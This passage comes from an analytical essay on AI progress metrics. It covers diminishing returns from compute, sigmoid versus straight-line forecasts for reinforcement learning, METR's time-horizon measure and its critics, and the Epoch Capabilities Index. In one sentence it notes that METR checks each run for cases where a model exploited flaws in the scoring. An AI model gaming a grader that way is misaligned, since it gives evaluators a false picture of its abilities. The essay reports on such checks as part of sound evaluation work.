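Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks that plots like these make poor returns look like success. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that computer scientists usually consider an approach hopeless if steady gains require exponentially more resources. He sees a similar problem in pretraining. In Kaplan's compute law, loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord notes that in most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

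The millionfold figure depends on the metric, though. Halving the loss from 6 to 3, as in Ord's example, raises the typical probability of the correct token from 0.25% to 5%. A twentyfold gain is still modest for a million times the compute, but it sounds much better than halving the loss.

Later in 2025, Ord compared the slopes of the two o1 plots. By his reading, 100 times the answering compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the compute. This roughly matches OpenAI's plot for o3, a later reasoning model, in which accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

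Part of the difference may arise because models tend to write longer chains of thought as reinforcement learning proceeds, so each training step uses more compute. If the length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows as the square of the steps, and 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A line that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of steps would then have half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

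Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to produce a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate is much less certain because he combined the exchange rate from the o1 plots with another rough exchange rate, between answering compute and pretraining compute. His argument about costs is stronger. Expanding reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training while it was a small share of that total, as in the first rows of the table. But he thought that by late 2025 the leading companies were probably close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

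### Cheaper results and more valuable ones

One reply is that the compute needed for a given score keeps falling. Ord accepts Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these are equivalent to increasing compute about twelvefold a year. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, scores rise by 10.8 points a year, with 4.8 of those points coming from better algorithms.

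Ord answers that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each level of accuracy without changing the curve's shape, so the next 10 points still take ten times as much compute as the last 10. The reduction can still be large. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on pretraining let the company match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

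The cost of answering matters too, because a company pays it every time someone uses the model. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of o3 cost $27 per puzzle in its cheaper setting, compared with about $5 for a person. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on these puzzles, expected the gap to close quickly.

Another reply is that a few points of accuracy can be worth a great deal. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. On the invented line, that thousandfold increase in spending adds only 30 points. Hardly anyone would pay $100,000 to answer a routine question, but the price could be worthwhile for a research problem that may need only one correct answer.

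Ord acknowledged that financial returns might grow much faster than test scores. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ben West pointed to a chart in which OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

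### Small gains on each step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the argument about value more exact. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p^H, the same formula as for exact match on a long answer. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for the length gives

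H = ln s / ln p

The table uses s = 0.5, so it shows the length of task that a model completes half the time.

| Success rate per step | Gain on previous row | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, the task length H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes H ten times longer. On a linear accuracy axis, the last two gains would be almost invisible.

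Compute still has diminishing returns. If the error rate falls as C^(−c), task length grows as C^c. With c = 0.5, for example, a tenfold increase in length takes 100 times the compute. But if compute grows by a constant factor each year, so does task length, which would fit the exponential growth METR has measured.

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep going on a very simple task. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model did not need outside knowledge or its own plan. The researchers tried Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first without written reasoning.

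All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Under the formula, a model that lasts 15 turns half the time has a success rate of about 95.5% per turn, clearly below the near-perfect accuracy of the first turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, but with at most four sizes per family, the researchers did not fit a scaling law.

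The constant-p assumption failed because accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the earlier answers had no errors, but they also got worse when there were some. A model that has made one error therefore becomes more likely to make another.

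Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possible reason is that the test removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn from scratch.

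In another test, models received all the words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would get about 99.99% of steps right and Claude about 99.95%. A gap of 0.04 percentage points would then account for a fivefold difference in length.

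Real tasks can also depart from the formula in the other direction. An agent can often notice a mistake and undo it, which the formula doesn't allow for. In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord also accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that agents' risk of failure per minute of work falls as a task goes on. This may partly reflect the mixture of tasks, since agents fail early on the hardest ones and the remaining attempts are mostly on easier ones. The choice of statistical model matters most at high reliability, where Hamilton's estimates of the task length that agents complete 99% of the time differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

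### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

To allow for a ceiling, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a sigmoid instead of a straight line:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers measured compute in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) and used more than 400,000 in total.

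Their main run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable beginning, and used it to forecast the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The results followed the forecast closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Fitted to the same part of the main run, the sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 64.5% and a power law predicted 100%. The real curve levelled off near 65%. When the researchers dropped some early data points, the power law's ceiling fell to 74% and the sigmoid's stayed the same. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

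Predicting accuracy after one doubling of compute is a fairly easy test if the curve is already close to its ceiling. With the fitted steepness of 1.7, each doubling in that region removes about 70% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. A model at 60% with a ceiling of 64.5% would reach about 63%, so even a forecast of no change would miss by only 3 points. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

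Khatri and colleagues' comparisons of training methods are more useful for deciding how to allocate compute. Some methods that led early on had lower ceilings and fell behind later. In one setup, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Ord's claim that better methods don't change the shape of the curve therefore doesn't hold in general for reinforcement learning. But some of the methods became unstable after a few thousand GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to earlier data would not predict that.

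### Do the curves hold at the frontier?

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows why it is hard to choose between a line and a sigmoid in advance. It used straight lines because most of its runs stopped long before levelling off, so the data barely constrained the ceiling. Only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, provided enough data to fit a sigmoid, and their ceilings were predictable from their pretraining loss.

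Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. Within the fitted range, the two curves were often almost identical. Beyond that range, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on coding problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts for mathematics tests were more reliable than those for coding and planning.

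Frontier companies have published less. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark in April 2026 shows success on the training problems rising in a straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. But Meta counts steps instead of compute, and it published no forecast made before the run. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the technology podcaster Patel that the company was seeing log-linear gains on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks, but he gave no figures in that exchange.

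The evidence from frontier models therefore supports a straight line over the range that companies have already covered. The published forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data, whereas Ord's estimates involve factors of 10,000 or more. These gains may also be unrepresentative, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and companies concentrate on the tasks they care about most. In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord said there was probably room for another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning before it matched pretraining, and perhaps one more after that. He expected progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

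## METR's time horizon: straight on a log axis, steep on a linear one

A score on a fixed test can't rise above 100%, even if models keep improving. METR avoids this ceiling by converting test results into lengths of time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of this horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

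On a linear axis 12 centimetres tall, GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes would be less than a millimetre above zero, and nearly all the growth would seem to have come after 2023. On a log axis of the same height, running from 2 seconds to 12 hours, GPT-4 is almost halfway up and the points lie close to a straight line, because the horizon has doubled at roughly equal intervals. The main disputes are whether the doubling will continue at this rate and whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress.

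### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Their suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR later expanded it to 228. A program scores each result. To estimate how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, typically collecting about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

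METR then runs each AI model about six times on every task and checks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. The time the model itself takes doesn't count. For each model, METR fits the curve

logit p = a − b·log₂ t

where t is the human time in minutes, p is the model's chance of success, a is higher for abler models, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the logit is zero, so log₂ t = a/b and

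50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

The table uses b = 0.5.

| a | Success on a 1-minute task | Success on a 64-minute task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 64 minutes |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 256 minutes |

Each extra unit of a adds two doublings and so makes the horizon four times longer, although success on the 1-minute task hardly changes.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With b = 0.5, the 50% horizon is about seven times the 80% horizon and nearly 600 times the 99% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because, as it explains on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they would require many more very short tasks and would be too sensitive to a few broken ones.

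Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. If repeated runs were independent and success depended only on human time, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

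### Nine points and a threefold rise

On the original suite, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved roughly 66%, 70% and 75% of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists their 50% horizons as 94, 138 and 289 minutes. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the raw score rose by about nine points while the horizon tripled.

This is about what you would expect from a suite that covers such a wide range of task lengths. If the tasks were spread evenly over the 14 doublings between 2 seconds and 8 hours, each doubling of the horizon would move about one fourteenth of them from mostly failed to mostly solved, raising the score by about 7 points. A threefold rise is 1.6 doublings, so it would raise the score by about 11 points, which is not far from nine. If METR had included more tasks lasting between one and five hours, the three models' scores would have been further apart. Their horizons should have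 changed much less, because the fitted curve depends on the success rate at each length, not on the number of tasks.

METR chose to measure difficulty by the logarithm of human time, so equal steps in a model's fitted ability, a/b, always appear as equal ratios of time. The straight line against release dates on a log axis is still a finding because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fitting doesn't use the dates. If scores had stalled after GPT-4, the horizons would have stalled too. METR found that a/b rises by a roughly constant amount each year, which becomes exponential growth when converted to human time.

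The choice of tasks still affects how fast the growth looks. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

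### A sigmoid that levels off at three and a half hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point, where a sigmoid begins to level off, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

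A fitted trend depends heavily on how its errors are measured. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. The table gives three hypothetical errors, with METR's horizon estimates from the original task suite.

| Model | METR's estimate | Value on an imagined curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
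|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 0.9 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 173 minutes | 190 minutes | 289 | 0.02 |

If a curve's errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error on the newest model counts ten times as much as a twofold error on GPT-4, and a thirtyfold error on GPT-2 counts for almost nothing. The 2025 models therefore determine the shape of the fitted curve. If the errors are measured in doublings, the early models matter at least as much as the late ones.

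Fitting the logarithms of METR's horizons suits the data better than minimizing squared error in minutes, which makes sense when every horizon is uncertain by about the same number of minutes. On the newer suite, METR gives GPT-4 a range of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes and Opus 4.5 a range of 170 to 729 minutes. The second range is much wider in minutes, but both extend about a factor of two in either direction.

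A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The sigmoid's inflection point is 6 June 2025, when horizons were a little over 100 minutes, so its ceiling is roughly 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. The next table compares METR's estimates with a sigmoid reconstructed from these values and an early doubling time of 12 weeks. The constants are approximate, but the curve should be close to the one that Ge and colleagues fitted.

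| Model | Release | METR's estimate | Reconstructed sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 63 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 83 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 131 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | 168 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 169 minutes |
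| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.1 hours |

The curve fits the 2025 models used in the fit well, but it is off by a factor of about 20 for GPT-4 and far too low for the two models that were not in the fit. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, so that model's horizon was already known to be above the curve's ceiling when the paper came out. The later estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than three times the ceiling. That estimate comes from METR's newer task suite, but switching suites raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%.

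Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR didn't fit its curve to minimise that error. The sigmoid also has an extra constant, and both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves.

Their second model treats a horizon as the product of two abilities, one from a model's basic training and one from learning to reason, each following its own sigmoid. The basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. They also proved, for a simplified version, that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first and levels off only after the last inflection point. On this view, METR's trend has held because reasoning arrived as gains from basic training were slowing, and it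 will end unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

They also tried exponentials in place of the two sigmoids, and the mean squared error rose to 2,875. That increase must come largely from the fitting method, which used success on individual tasks, rather than from the exponential shape. With its reasoning term shrunk almost to zero, the exponential version could have matched METR's own curve, whose error was 340. The poor result is therefore not strong evidence against exponential growth.

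The forecast from the two sigmoids stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then falls below it. METR's original trend starts at 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every 196 days, so it reaches between six and seven hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February. METR's exponential trend was therefore also too low, but by much less than the single sigmoid.

METR rejects sigmoids for a different reason: while growth shows no sign of slowing, tiny differences in the data can give wildly different ceilings. Suppose an exponential trend has reached a value E and the true curve is a sigmoid with ceiling K. Its height is then

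h = E/(1 + E/K)

When the exponential E is at 1% of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 1% below it. The sigmoid is 9% lower when E is at 10% of the ceiling, and a factor of two lower only when E equals the ceiling. A factor of two is about the size of the uncertainty in METR's individual estimates. Having estimates for many models makes the gap easier to detect, but a plateau could still be fairly close before anyone could see it in the data.

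Growth has to end eventually, because no trend in compute or spending can continue forever, but this doesn't help predict when. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible. They are right that the fit alone can't rule out a plateau, but their claim that the data already failed to support exponential growth over shorter periods has held up much less well.

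### Equal ratios that are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), which all the models share and which can be steep in some places and flat in others:

logit p = a − b·f(log₂ t)

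They also tried a second version, which gives each task its own difficulty and uses the time humans take only to predict that difficulty. This version allows for groups of similar tasks and for the tendency of repeated runs on one task to give similar results.

The curve was almost straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So, on average, a task that takes a person half an hour was not much harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so cover the same distance on METR's log axis.

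If the curve were a quarter as steep between 2 and 32 minutes as elsewhere, an improvement that would normally double the horizon would instead multiply it by 16, taking a model from 2 minutes to 32. A chart would show four doublings, which readers might mistake for a sudden acceleration.

Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their statistical model on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both predicted success better than METR's straight line on all 12 scores. The gains came mostly from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% ranges. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for it comes from the combined result. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

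They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled their own ability scores (the a in the formula) and plotted them on METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's, with an R² of 0.996. METR's published horizons were closer to these ability scores than to the corrected horizons. The plot may therefore be a good record of progress on this set of tasks even if its axis doesn't quite measure time. But equal steps in such ability scores may not mean equal progress, and Gregory Lewis argued in an August 2026 essay that general ability has no good vertical axis.

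Forecasts of longer horizons depend on whether f stays straight for tasks that take people weeks, and nobody knows whether it does. If f flattens, a modest improvement in models could raise horizons sharply, and if it gets steeper, horizon growth could slow even while models improve as fast as before. A straight line fitted to the shorter tasks would not predict either change.

The time a task takes humans can also be a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two were only weakly related on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. The formula still produces a horizon in such cases, but it has little meaning.

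### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
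|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Error ranges widen by 14% |
| Count people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so if slower people tend to give up, a task looks shorter than it is. Other errors probably make tasks look longer. METR thinks its times overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the people it hires start without any background on the task.

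The log axis explains why the doubling time is so much steadier. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the line moves down without changing its slope. Only an error whose factor changes with task length can change the slope. Such an error could arise if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. If this made each true doubling of task length look like only 0.8 of a doubling, a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be about 105.

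The longest tasks are the most prone to such an error. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks estimated to take people at least 8 hours, but METR had human timings for only five of them.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member counts 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a fitting mistake in March. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

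METR published a new version of the plot on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The METR staff member had correctly predicted that agents were unlikely to still be failing half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

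People who agree that growth is exponential can still forecast quite different dates if they estimate the doubling time from different periods. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 40 hours (a working week) to 167 hours (a working month).

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | From a week to a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 months |
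| Since 2023, suite of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 9 months |
| Since 2024, suite of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 6 months |
| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times | 7 months |

All these doubling times come mainly from tasks that a program can score. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so horizons may have grown faster on them than in other kinds of work. METR therefore included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

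Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also says METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models are evidently improving at the task, but a few such grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks without a checkable answer will remain hard to establish.

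### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's trend is a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. It uses data released by OpenAI and Google on how well their models handle real tasks for employees, and compares the 80% horizons implied by those data with the horizons that METR's trend would suggest. When Naam matched the models, the horizons from METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, he put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

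Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement but a conversion into METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 in February was about an hour. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have reached about four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. A 20-fold gap is still very large, but much of the 133-fold gap comes from the conversion.

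In an addendum, Naam considers three objections, including that the Epoch index may not be the right measure and that Anthropic, which has released less of this kind of data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Differences between the best models and the ones used in the comparison may account for about a factor of four, since matching the models reduces the ratios in Naam's figures from 133 and 177 to 33 and 41.

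The remaining objection is that some real requests are impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing. This shortens the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Under METR's formula with b = 0.5, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of almost seven and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.6. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. METR checks its tasks for faults, so its suite should contain few impossible ones.

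The human times may not be comparable either. An employee who knows the code may need ten minutes for a repair that would take one of METR's contractors two hours. The same repair would then count as a ten-minute task in the company's data and a two-hour task in METR's.

METR acknowledges that a gap remains between how models perform on its tasks and how they perform on real work. On its results page, METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work, that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, and that horizons for different kinds of valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

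Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap. If real tasks were harder by a constant factor, horizons in real work would follow a lower line with the same slope on a log axis, and would reach any given length a fixed number of months later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a twentyfold gap is a delay of about 16 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the delay gets longer every month. Four months is about one doubling at METR's recent pace, which is too short to establish a separate trend, especially if employees gave the models harder work as they improved.

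## The Epoch Capabilities Index: how its unit of ability is set

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours came from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Like METR, Epoch AI wanted a measure that can keep rising after models reach the ceiling of any single test. The best models' ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizons for many of the same models have grown exponentially. Both charts show much the same progress, but it looks steady on the ECI chart and explosive on METR's.

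### Connecting tests through shared models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m an ability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. They assume that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve. This curve is the link function, which converts the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change on either side of that point.

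The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

The old model is 1 unit below the easier test's difficulty, and the middle model is 2 units above it. The middle model is also 1 unit below the harder test's difficulty, so the harder test is 3 units harder than the easier one. The new model is level with the harder test, which puts it 4 units above the old model.

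Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a program adjusts them and the abilities together until the formula's scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

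The newest and hardest benchmarks are difficult to place on the difficulty scale because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues therefore think their fit probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

### The zero, the unit and the link

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage measures how much more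 able GPT-5 is.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But which gains count as equal depends on the link function. With a logistic link and a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is one unit of ability, from 50% to 88% is two, and from 88% to 95% is about one more. That last unit might matter most to a company that wants to automate customer service, because it cuts the error rate by more than half. The first successes may matter far more to a mathematician who needs one correct proof.

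Other S-shaped links give different sizes for the same gains. Alternatives include the cumulative normal curve, which is common, and the asymmetric curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy. In the table, each link is scaled so that the rise from 27% to 50% equals one unit.

| Rise in score | Logistic | Cumulative normal | Krajewski's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 27% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
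| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The slope determines how many index points a model must gain to raise its score on a benchmark by a given amount. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, this will take them 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A rapid rise on one benchmark may therefore only mean that its questions are all about equally hard.

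### A straight line since 2024

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. Reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The trend for reasoning models used records up to June 2026. Extended to 9 November, it gave a score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, but at the very edge of the forecast range rather than clearly outside it. Epoch had also changed its statistical method since making the forecast, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on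 average. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later in November, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Training compute explains part of the rise. Within three of Meta's Llama families, Ho and colleagues found that ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. On their original scale, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units, compared with a gap of 0.56 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain, since the central estimates for separate families ranged from fourfold to 20-fold.

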